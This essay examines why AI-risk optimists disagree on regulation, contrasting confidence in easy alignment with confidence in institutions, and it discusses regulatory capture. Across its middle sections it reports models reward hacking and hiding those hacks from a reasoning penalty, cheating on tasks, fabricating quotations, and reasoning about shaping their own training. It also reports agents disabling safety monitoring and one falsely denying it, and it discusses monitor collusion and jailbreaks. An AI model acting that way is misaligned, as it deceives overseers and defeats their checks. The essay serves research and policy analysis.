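# Why optimists about AI risk disagree on regulation: easy alignment versus capable institutions

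## Two reasons to expect AI to go well, and the policies drawn from them

Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, from harm to very large numbers of people up to human extinction. Many people who have studied the question think the risk is low, but for different reasons. Some expect AI systems to be technically easy to control. Others expect governments, companies, researchers and the public to notice problems and respond before the damage becomes irreversible. The first group therefore often opposes safety regulation as unnecessary or harmful, while the second relies on regulation and adaptation for protection.

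People who agree on the size of the risk can still disagree about the law. *AI is easy to control* (2023), by the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes and disputes that figure in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Someone else might arrive at the same 1% by reasoning that lawmakers will require testing, companies will report accidents and regulators will act on the reports. If a legislature considered a bill for mandatory testing, a reader persuaded by Pope and Belrose would see it as a burden with little benefit, because there is so little risk left to reduce. The other person's estimate is as low as 1% partly because they expect laws like it to pass.

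The optimist who trusts institutions and puts a percentage on AI risk is partly hypothetical. A leading statement of the institutional case, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), gives no percentage. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote it for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, and they think such percentages have no sound basis.

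### Misalignment and misuse

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. This takes work because developers train modern systems rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. During training, the system produces an output, a scoring procedure rates it, and the training program adjusts the system's internal numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Where the score and the intention differ, training pushes the system toward a higher score. Narayanan and Kapoor recall a program built to race boats in a video game that learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points and never finishing the race.

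A misaligned system acts against the intent of its developer or user. This is harmless in a boat game, but the worry is about a far more capable system, with access to money, computers or machinery, that pursues the wrong goal and resists correction.

Misuse is harm people do with an AI system that works as they wish. For example, a fraudster asks for a persuasive email to an office worker and gets one. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the model has no information about whether the email is for marketing or theft. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this defence brittle and doubt that anyone can fix it, because whether a request is harmful usually depends on facts not available to the model.

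Evidence that AI systems do what people want is a reason to worry less about misalignment, but not about misuse, because a system that follows instructions closely may serve a bad user very well. Confidence in institutions is a reason to worry less about both, since a well-defended hospital network is harder to break into whether the intruder is a criminal with an AI tool or an AI system acting on its own.

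Other classifications add a third kind of risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks such as labour market disruption. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, if disruption is severe enough. The arithmetic that follows covers only misalignment.

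### Two chances multiplied

For misalignment, the disagreement fits on one line:

**risk from misalignment = p × q**

Here *p* is the chance that standard methods, as developers actually apply them, leave a dangerous system misaligned, and *q* is the chance that society then fails to catch and contain it. Because *q* is conditional on the system being misaligned, the two can be multiplied even if they have common causes. For example, a careless industry might also have weakened its regulators.

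Suppose a company trains a system able to do serious damage, and the training leaves it with a tendency to pursue its task by forbidden means. That event counts toward *p*, and what happens next counts toward *q*. Catastrophe then requires every remaining safeguard to fail. Testers may notice the tendency before release, or the company's monitoring may flag it afterwards. A bank or power company may withstand the system's first attempt to break in, and a government may order a shutdown.

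A technical-ease optimist thinks AI risk is low mainly because *p* is small. On this view, methods that exist or soon will can make AI systems do what their developers intend. An institutional optimist thinks the risk is low mainly because *q* is small. If *p* × *q* is 1%, the methods could be good and the institutions hopeless, or the reverse.

The opposing policies follow from this. Most safety regulation is meant to lower *q*, though some of it, such as a duty to test a model and correct its faults, also lowers *p*. If *p* is already tiny, halving *q* removes very little risk, and the costs of the regulation remain. If *p* is sizeable and *q* is small, then *q* is small partly because of rules, inspectors and prepared defences, and it would rise without them. An institutional optimist's low estimate of risk already assumes these measures will be in place, so it can't be used to show that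 regulation is unnecessary.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) draw a similar distinction in *AI Survival Stories*. They start from a two-step argument for doom, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. They give four ways it could fail. In two, AI never becomes that powerful, either because of scientific barriers or because humanity bans the research. In the other two, AI becomes extremely powerful but doesn't destroy humanity. In "alignment", the systems' own goals keep them from doing so, which corresponds to a small *p*. In "oversight", people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems, which corresponds to part of a small *q*. Institutional optimism is broader than oversight, because institutional optimists also expect society to absorb harm that nobody detected in time.

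The definition of *p* includes the words "as developers actually apply them" because of an objection from Byrnes. He writes that even if an easy technical solution existed, people might not use it. Some would build an AI that badly wants a result because they badly want that result themselves. Others would come to think it unethical to make only subservient machines, or would try making other kinds just to see what happens. Assuming for the sake of argument that an easy solution exists, Byrnes still expects a catastrophic takeover, though he allows that reasonable people can disagree about how the contest between controlled and uncontrolled AI would end. Although his objection does not show that *p* is large, it shows that success in the laboratory is not enough to make *p* small, because *p* also depends on how thousands of people behave, which institutions influence.

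Alignment can also succeed by degrees, which a single value of *p* doesn't capture. Boaz Barak (2025), in *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, compares alignment to cryptography, where a longer key makes a successful attack less likely but not impossible. He believes AI systems can learn to follow the words and intent of their instructions and to report faithfully on what they do. Partial success worries him more than total failure, because companies might align systems well enough to deploy them widely and discover the rare, damaging failures too late.

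Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting numbers into the formula. A car insurer can estimate risk from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate it from the exact odds of the game, but there is neither a record of AI catastrophes nor a precise model of them, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until more measurements settled the question. These are good reasons to distrust anyone's estimate of 1%. The formula is still useful for locating a disagreement, because people only need to say which of its two terms they are relying on.

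### From disclosure to a pause

"Regulation" covers measures that differ greatly in cost and in who must follow them. The table lists them roughly from least to most burdensome, although a harsh liability rule can be more burdensome than a lenient licensing requirement.

| Measure | What the law requires | How it is meant to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Developers publish how they test their models and manage risk, and tell the authorities when something goes wrong | Lowers *q*: outsiders learn of failures sooner |
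| Outside audits | Independent experts examine a model or a company's safety practices | Lowers both: developers can fix faults before release, and outsiders can check their assurances |
| Liability | Companies pay for harm their systems cause | Mainly lowers *p*: prevention becomes cheaper than paying damages |
| Licensing | Nobody may train or release certain models without official permission | Lowers both: officials can refuse a model that fails its tests |
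| Limits on open weights | Developers may not publish the parameters of certain models, which would let anyone run and modify them | Lowers *q*: the developer can still monitor or withdraw the model |
| Pause on development | Developers stop training more capable systems for a time | Gives researchers time to lower *p* and governments time to lower *q* |

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "nonproliferation" for policies that try to keep dangerous AI capabilities in few hands, including licensing, bans on open weights, and export controls on hardware and software. They oppose these policies, with limited exceptions.

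In an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features that make a government measure "extraordinary" and so in need of stronger justification. It restricts activity because of anticipated harm. It burdens parties who are not directly responsible for that harm, as when a limit on releases falls on the company that made a tool rather than the criminal who would misuse it. And it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. By these tests, a statute on incident reporting is fairly ordinary, a licensing statute is less so, and a pause imposed by emergency decree would meet all three. The second test fits misuse better than misalignment, because the developer is the obvious party to hold responsible for a misaligned system.

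The measures also differ in timing, since licensing and pauses act before any harm has happened and liability acts mostly afterwards. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Someone confident that *p* is small sees little danger in waiting. An institutional optimist can safely wait only if warnings arrive in time to act on them, which makes disclosure and incident reporting more important than such light requirements might seem.

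Other measures leave AI models alone and strengthen what they might damage. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders, so that someone with AI-written instructions for a pathogen cannot buy the material to make it. Hospitals, schools and power companies can get help finding and fixing security flaws in their computer systems. These measures build resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm, whatever its source. They lower *q* without changing *p*, and they also reduce misuse.

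Kapoor and Narayanan stress that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, which makes it easier for opponents of AI regulation to accept. But it costs public money and needs legislation and many agencies working together. Someone who opposes AI regulation because they think governments are clumsy has some reason to doubt that governments will manage resilience either.

### The main authors, and where they overlap

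Belrose and Pope are the clearest examples of optimists who expect alignment to be technically easy. They mainly argue that developers can read and change every number inside an AI model, which nobody can do with a human brain. Belrose has also argued that pausing development would raise the risk of catastrophe. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Pope won a $50,000 first prize in a 2023 essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy for arguing against the idea that AI might suddenly become much more capable and abandon human values in the process. He does not reject all regulation and has written that some rules could spread power over AI more widely.

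Among the institutional optimists, Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, argued in late 2023 that society would take AI risk seriously without much prompting and that governments would tighten their rules as systems grew more powerful. He did not want as much regulation as possible, and he worried more about hasty, badly designed rules than about a lack of them. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident because many layers of human control surround important decisions and new technology spreads slowly through the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank event, Narayanan answers the question of how prepared the world is for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

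They are also fairly relaxed about *p*. They see deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, though an important one, and expect organisations to reject a system that misinterprets its instructions long before giving it any serious responsibility. They support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but reject licensing. Their optimism about government has limits, and the 2026 essay calls government's record on resilience underwhelming.

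Barak, who describes himself as a member of OpenAI's alignment team and a professor of computer science at Harvard, is the hardest to place. Like Belrose and Pope, he thinks the technical problem is solvable, but he does not conclude that AI will be safe without further effort. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (January 2025), he points out that commercial aviation took 50 years to cut its death rate by roughly a factor of a hundred, even with every incentive to be safe, and that institutions will not have that long with AI. The essay also gives a reason for hope that does not require every system to be well aligned or legislators to act quickly. Barak argues that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea's present arsenal might have conquered the world two centuries ago, but today the country is a poor outcast. A misaligned system would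 face the same disadvantage if most of the world's AI worked for responsible people. This is also an argument that *q* is small, but it relies on the balance of computing power.

By March 2026, Barak's assessments of alignment and of society's readiness for AI had diverged. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he reports that models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, though not fast enough to match the rising stakes. He also reports that society "is not ready for AI" and shows no sign of getting ready. He calls this perhaps the best argument for a pause, but he does not support one because he thinks it infeasible and is not confident that governments would use the time wisely.

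## Why some researchers expect AI to be easy to control

Technical-ease optimists think that *p*, the chance that standard methods leave a dangerous system misaligned, is small. They compare AI systems with people. Parents, employers and governments can influence a person only from the outside, through upbringing, pay, argument or threats, and most people still turn out reasonably cooperative. Developers can use versions of these methods on an AI system, and they can also change its internal workings directly. The optimists reason that this stronger set of tools should work better on AI systems than outside influence alone works on people.

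### The white-box argument

Belrose set out this reasoning in 2023 while arguing against pausing AI development, and she and Pope repeated much of it in *AI is easy to control*. Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The program combines the weights with an input to produce a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, and finally an output. Developers can read and change every one of these numbers, so Belrose calls the system a "white box". A human brain is a "black box" by comparison, because scans show only coarse traces of its activity and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of its 86 billion neurons.

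Full access makes a powerful kind of training possible. Developers first choose a measure of error, such as how far a model's answers fall short of what human raters prefer. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight at once, how much a small change in that weight would raise or lower the error. A procedure called gradient descent uses the result to adjust each weight:

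**new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error**

The training program calculates whether increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, then adjusts the weight in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these two steps until performance stops improving. By contrast, a parent who wants a more honest child cannot calculate which connections in the child's brain to strengthen.

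Suppose a model gives helpful answers while some of its circuitry works on a secret plan to kill its users. Backpropagation adjusts that circuitry too, even if the model never mentions the plan. Belrose argues that gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well, and the plan does nothing to improve the answers. Training would therefore almost surely dismantle the circuitry and reuse it for something that does.

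Gradient descent is best at removing a plan that doesn't help the model score well in training. If a model behaved well in training to keep its goals intact, that plan would be partly responsible for its good scores, so gradient descent would be less likely to remove it.

Belrose also draws on biology. Animals have innate reward systems that adjust their brains directly, and in humans these reliably produce empathy, parental feeling and a desire for revenge. The reward signals must be simple, because the genome has little room to encode them. She infers that simple reward signals could instil lasting motives in an AI system. Byrnes answers that nobody knows what the human signals are, so their simplicity is little help. Developers train models on the judgements of adult raters, which he considers different from the innate drives that helped to form those adults.

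Byrnes accepts that developers have full access to a model's weights, but he says this doesn't mean they understand the model. If a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, explaining why it didn't answer "banana" might take decades of work, while an aircraft designer could explain far sooner why a plane tends to pitch left. He thinks neither full access nor poor understanding is enough on its own to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic. Kaj Sotala, commenting on Byrnes's essay, expected researchers to have good tools for such questions in less than a decade.

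The white-box argument does not need explanations of this kind, because gradient descent changes behaviour whether or not anyone understands the circuits. But developers then need the error measure to capture everything they care about, and they need to predict what else the training will strengthen. They are still poor at predicting this. Apollo Research is an organisation that tests AI models for deception and related behaviour. In December 2026, its paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* described the discussion of why some traits become more common in training as dominated by qualitative arguments. It proposed a first framework for measuring the pressures involved.

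Byrnes also doubts that the argument covers every kind of AI. People can keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it, which he attributes to the brain's cruder way of editing desires. He expects the most powerful future systems to learn more like brains do, changing their own weights while they think. If they instead resemble today's language models, he finds many of Belrose and Pope's claims plausible. Belrose replied that the argument applies to almost any system that developers train by adjusting its internals. She also asked why anyone would expect the human reward system to erase every secret desire.

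### Three ways to control a person or a machine

In *AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse*, Pope (2023) compares AI systems with people more systematically. He sorts methods of control into prompting, training and direct changes to cognition, and argues that each works better on AI systems than on people.

| Method | On people | On AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: changing what the target sees or hears | Offers, threats, arguments and emotional appeals, with consequences for anyone caught lying | Developers control the entire input, can try many versions in secret and can tailor a prompt to the model's internals |
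| Training: changing what the target learns | Parenting, schooling and propaganda, which alter a small part of a person's experience | Developers choose all the data and the reward for each action, then test the result in millions of situations |
| Direct changes to cognition | Crude and mostly illegal, such as getting someone drunk | Developers can alter the model's internal activity while it runs |

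Pope expects AIs to become even easier to control relative to people, because research on controlling AIs is much easier. An experimenter can restore a model to its original state after each trial, so one experiment doesn't affect the next. Models are also cheap to study and have no legal right to refuse. Spending $50 million to gain perfect control of one person would make little economic sense, but a developer who spent that on one model could then run any number of copies of it. Pope thinks this controllability could also give a few people too much power.

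The advantage of testing in secret has since weakened. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. A developer can still run a million tests, but if a model behaves better when it detects one, the results will consistently make it look better behaved than it is.

Byrnes questions how useful it is to control an AI's inputs. A person can work out something important about string theory while lying in bed staring into space, and he expects future AI systems to make similar progress without new input. If a system also keeps learning as it works, the results of an experiment on yesterday's version may not hold for today's. Belrose replied that developers can cut a model's reasoning short, make it explain itself in ordinary language or return it to an earlier state. They can also let it keep learning during the experiment and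 observe the results. In her view, unstable learning would damage a system's abilities as well as its alignment, so developers would have a strong reason to fix it.

Pope and his critics also disagree about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Pope sees a jailbreak as a contest between two people who are both controlling the model successfully, and says that calling the model uncontrollable is like blaming a ping-pong ball for changing direction. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher who also commented on Byrnes's essay, argues that if a developer wants a model never to produce racist text and a user can get it to with a little effort, the user has succeeded at alignment and the developer has failed. Pope has a point about *p*, since a jailbroken model is still following somebody's instructions, but his argument does little to address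 worries about misuse.

Pope also responds to concerns about deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues some unrelated goal and behaves well in training only as a means to it. Some researchers consider this likely because a huge number of possible goals would lead a model to behave that way. Pope thinks neural networks favour the shortest chain of internal steps that solves a problem, and a model that starts from a hidden goal and reasons about training needs more steps to reach a good answer than one that simply gives it. Marks agrees with Pope and Belrose about many of the advantages developers have, but he doesn't trust anyone's understanding of such tendencies enough to treat Pope's argument as strong evidence. Today's models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a plan could develop over many steps even if the circuits inside the network are short.

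### What the 1% estimate leaves out

Belrose and Pope estimate about a 1% risk of human extinction from AI systems that escape human control. Belrose has said that this estimate excludes misuse.

The figure, though the best-known technical estimate, also depends partly on somebody noticing dangerous systems and stopping them. When Byrnes objected that some people would build uncontrolled systems even if safe methods existed, Belrose answered that good people have kept dangerous people more or less in check for millennia, and that well-behaved AI systems should be able to do the same with rogue ones. This is an argument about *q*, the chance that society fails to contain a misaligned system.

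Belrose assumes gradual progress as well. She thinks nearly all the catastrophic risk from misalignment comes from sudden, large jumps in AI capability, which would leave no time to find and correct mistakes, and she considers such jumps very unlikely. If progress is gradual, developers can use well-tested systems to help train slightly better ones. She and Pope expect this process to continue indefinitely, even once systems far exceed human ability.

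Each handover in such a chain must be very reliable. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing good alignment to the next and nobody catches the failures, the chance that ten handovers all succeed is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. To keep the total risk near 1%, each handover could fail only about once in a thousand times.

Ryan Greenblatt, now chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, accepted in the same discussion of Byrnes's essay that the chain would hold if every generation were strongly aligned with the one before. But he thought developers might achieve only a weaker kind of control, in which they monitored a system closely enough to get useful work from it even though it would act against them given the chance. Once that work became too difficult for people to check, developers would have no sound basis for trusting what the system built next. Greenblatt was still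 moderately hopeful that AI systems of roughly human ability could speed up safety research enough, provided the world could delay more dangerous systems by one to three years at a critical point. Such a delay would probably require government action or an agreement between companies.

Marks was very optimistic about systems not much smarter than the smartest humans. He worried about systems far beyond that level, working in the outside world where people can't follow most of what they do. Training rewards answers that look good to raters, so a capable enough model might learn to plant errors that raters miss or to tamper with the sensors they rely on. It might also learn to value the press of a "thumbs-up" button instead of the satisfaction the button is meant to record. He pointed out that both tendencies could appear abruptly, because training can't reward a trick before a model is clever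 enough to pull it off. If so, years of good behaviour by weaker models would be weak evidence about how stronger ones will behave. He thought a risk estimate below 1% was too low without a concrete plan for passing alignment from one generation of models to the next.

### Arguments from how models behave

More recent optimists rely less on how training works and more on the models it has produced. Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, argues that models have become better at following their developers' intentions as training has intensified, the opposite of the traditional worry. Models learn what people regard as good and bad from the enormous amount of human writing they train on first, so later training only has to push them toward values they already represent.

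One of Garriga-Alonso's examples is an experiment in which Apollo Research had a model play a stock trader. Its colleagues gave it a tip about a merger, warned it about insider trading, and told it that everyone was counting on it. The model bought the shares. Garriga-Alonso compares the model to a subordinate guessing what the boss wants but won't say aloud. The rate of misconduct fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged the trade and rose to nearly 100% when they encouraged it.

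He also cites an experiment by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave that directly used white-box access. They built a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity, then trained the model with a reward based on the detector's output. Lies fell from 25% to 5%. The model could in principle have learned to fool the detector, which the researchers never updated during training, but it became more honest instead.

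Readers quickly offered counterexamples. One had asked a chatbot for quotations from a scanned PDF and received convincing but made-up ones. Garriga-Alonso tried the same document and got a short, genuine quotation. But the model had supplied it from memory, and it disclosed that it couldn't read the file only after he asked for more. He said this had changed his mind a little. Another reader cited Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.5, which cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time even when instructed to report such tasks and not to cheat. So a clear instruction doesn't always reduce misconduct to almost zero, as it did in the trading experiment.

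Garriga-Alonso thinks the best objection to his view is that models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He replies that models this weak would also reveal any takeover plot in their written reasoning, "unless you train them not to", and that nobody has found such a plot there.

Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, makes a more limited claim. He says alignment remains unsolved and current models lie, disobey instructions and cheat on tasks, but he thinks their failures have a limit, which he calls "bounded misalignment". A model may satisfy the letter of a request and miss its purpose, or pursue a task so eagerly that it breaks rules the user obviously wanted kept. By and large, it doesn't pretend to do the task while working toward an unrelated goal of its own.

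If that is right, developers can use models to monitor other models. The worker and the monitor have different instructions and no shared secret goal, so nothing would lead them to collude. Suppose each monitor misses one bad action in five and the misses are independent. Three monitors would all miss only one bad action in 125. If the monitors were colluding, adding more of them would achieve nothing. Bounded misalignment also lets developers use monitors at least as capable as the worker, instead of having to rely on weaker, trusted ones.

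The arithmetic is probably too optimistic, because monitors with similar training may share blind spots even if they don't collude. Barak doesn't rule out that scheming will emerge as models improve, but he notes that current models are already very capable. An OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry with reasoning whose summary alone filled 125 pages, so an inability to plan can't be the whole reason that researchers haven't seen long-term plots.

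He is more concerned about the use of AI to develop more AI. He thinks misalignment will almost certainly grow or shrink over many rounds of improvement, because it is unlikely to stay exactly level. He expects developers can make it shrink with enough effort and investment, without new discoveries, but says this remains to be seen.

*No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that other specialists have become more hopeful too. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the risk of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, still described the field as working "on easy mode" because models weren't yet really superhuman. The article also cites Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, who thinks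 safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation.

### Evidence from 2026

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut the developer didn't intend. In one small training run, separate from Google's production models, a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words associated with hacking fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at a roughly constant rate.

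Gradient descent worked as designed here. The penalty discouraged the model from mentioning its hacking, so it mentioned hacking less but kept doing it. This is consistent with Belrose's narrow claim that training removes hidden plans that earn no reward, because these shortcuts did earn reward. The run is a bigger problem for Garriga-Alonso, who relies on models' written reasoning as evidence that they aren't plotting. He had acknowledged that developers could train models to conceal things, but Google's case shows that they can do it by mistake. The run was small and involved shortcuts on tasks, so it isn't evidence of a hidden wish for power.

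Apollo Research found behavior closer to the pattern that would defeat the white-box argument. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that, in routine tests, the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect its later training. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely in future. Nobody had prompted this, and the test scenarios didn't mention training. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended and so keep those goals.

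GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, not carrying out a hostile plan. The researchers' best guess is that the habit came from the model's efforts to earn reward during training. The case still shows that one ingredient of deceptive alignment can arise without anyone trying to produce it, which weakens Pope's argument that training favours simpler routes. However, the researchers found the habit by reading the model's reasoning, as Garriga-Alonso would hope.

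Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving. Agents are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two further cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation for it.

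Over-persistence would fit Barak's description of a model that breaks obvious rules in its eagerness to finish a task. The false denial fits less well, and the target also matters because his case for bounded misalignment depends on monitoring that works. These cases show that standard methods, as a leading developer applies them, sometimes fail in real use. Estimating how often they fail would also require knowing how many tasks the agents completed safely.

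Marks and Belrose disagreed about whether good behaviour would carry over to much stronger systems. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

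This testimony comes from people with privileged access, and it counts against the view that control simply gets easier as models improve. But it is weaker evidence about *p* than it may seem, since a model can be unsafe to release because of what criminals would do with it. Without the test results, outsiders can't tell how much of the employees' fear is about misuse and how much is about models that resist control.

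## The objection that AI companies will capture their regulators

Anyone who doubts that alignment is easy may want public officials to check the companies' work. A common objection is based on the history of other industries, where rules that lawmakers presented as protection for the public have often ended up protecting established firms. If that happens with AI, regulation will impose its costs without lowering *q*, the chance that society fails to contain a misaligned system.

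### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler made the classic argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Governments have a power to coerce that companies lack, and an industry can use it to obtain subsidies, shut out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler expected industries to prefer shutting out competitors to receiving subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that claim a share. By 1971, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

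Voters put up with this partly because each loses so little. Stigler put the cost of oil import quotas at $5 billion a year or more, about $25 per American. Oil companies had far more reason to follow the policy. A small group of producers can also organise more easily than millions of consumers can (ProMarket, 2021).

Stigler tested whether rules follow economic interests by comparing the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted strict limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. The limits were stricter where rail journeys were short and looser where farmers owned many trucks. They were also looser where the roads were better, as one would expect if officials were trying only to prevent road damage. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel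 trucks.

A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. His evidence doesn't always show regulation favouring large firms. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily oil input and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms had more influence in politics than in the market.

Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's defence of a less absolute version of the theory. A rule can improve safety and still favour large firms. American drug companies must prove that their medicines are safe and effective, and established companies can afford this more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but the cost of complying drove many small banks out of the market.

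Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Later researchers have widened the idea. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), set two conditions for capture, which are that a policy goes against the public interest and that it does so because industry influenced policymakers. This excludes lobbying for a good law and bad laws that companies had no part in. But if a company gets a useful safety law weakened, the result meets both conditions, even if the company never asked for a rule against its rivals.

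Companies can capture their regulators in several ways. A company may ask for requirements that it can afford and its competitors can't. Officials may depend on the industry for technical knowledge and come to see problems as the industry does. Staff also move between government and companies (the "revolving door"), so an official who hopes for a job in the industry has a reason to go easy on it. The usual safeguards are independent review of new rules, public money for technical experts in government, and limits on the jobs officials may take after they leave.

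### The argument applied to AI

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this case for a wide audience in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He drew a comparison with Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from selling it illegally. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that his Baptists are those who spread a moral panic about AI, and his bootleggers are those who take advantage of it. By bootleggers he meant chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source competitors.

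The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Large AI companies gain from costly rules, because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't.
2. Regulators know less about AI than the companies do and must rely on them for information.
3. The rules will therefore protect large companies without making AI safer.

Even if AI companies shape regulation in their favour, it doesn't follow that the regulation will fail to reduce risk. Drug regulation favours large companies and still keeps some dangerous medicines off the market. A critic of AI regulation also needs a reason to think that political pressure will remove the parts that work.

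*AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) uses the American environmental movement of the 1970s as an example. The movement won some of the most powerful regulations ever passed, including a law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. Tabarrok says this law now has exemptions for oil and gas but none for solar or wind farms, and that its paperwork hurts a clean-energy start-up such as Terraform Industries far more than it hurts Shell. He expects AI safety campaigners to do no better, especially as many of them want a similar system of permits.

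He also worries about organised groups other than AI companies. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the Senate in 2023, senators asked about royalties for musicians and local news. One senator quoted Altman's warning about humanity's continued existence and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on Tabarrok's essay, said he had seen very little writing by supporters of regulation on how capture might increase the risk of extinction, for example because governments might be worse at alignment than companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, replied that he had raised capture many times and had probably called it the most likely outcome. He still favoured some regulation, as one might favour surgery for a patient who would probably die without it. He wanted targeted rules, such as a duty to tell the public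 what a company's internal systems can do. He would also have welcomed a pause, partly because he thought a simple rule was harder to capture than a complicated one. He feared that rules based on testing models and reducing their risks would in effect pause all but the largest companies.

### What companies want from regulation

Wei and colleagues looked for evidence in 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but to nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none at all. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. Most also thought American AI policy didn't yet amount to capture. The sample was small and not random,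 so these counts show only what some well-placed people believed then.

The better-known accusation is the opposite, that an AI company wants too much regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing", according to the technology news site The Decoder.

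Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers.

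Suppose the law costs a company $5 million a year. That would be a quarter of the revenue of a start-up making $20 million, but the exemption means the start-up pays nothing. A company with $600 million in revenue would have to pay less than 1% of it. That share is nearly 12 times what Anthropic would pay, since Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, but it is still small. A disclosure law with such an exemption is therefore a poor way to shut out rivals.

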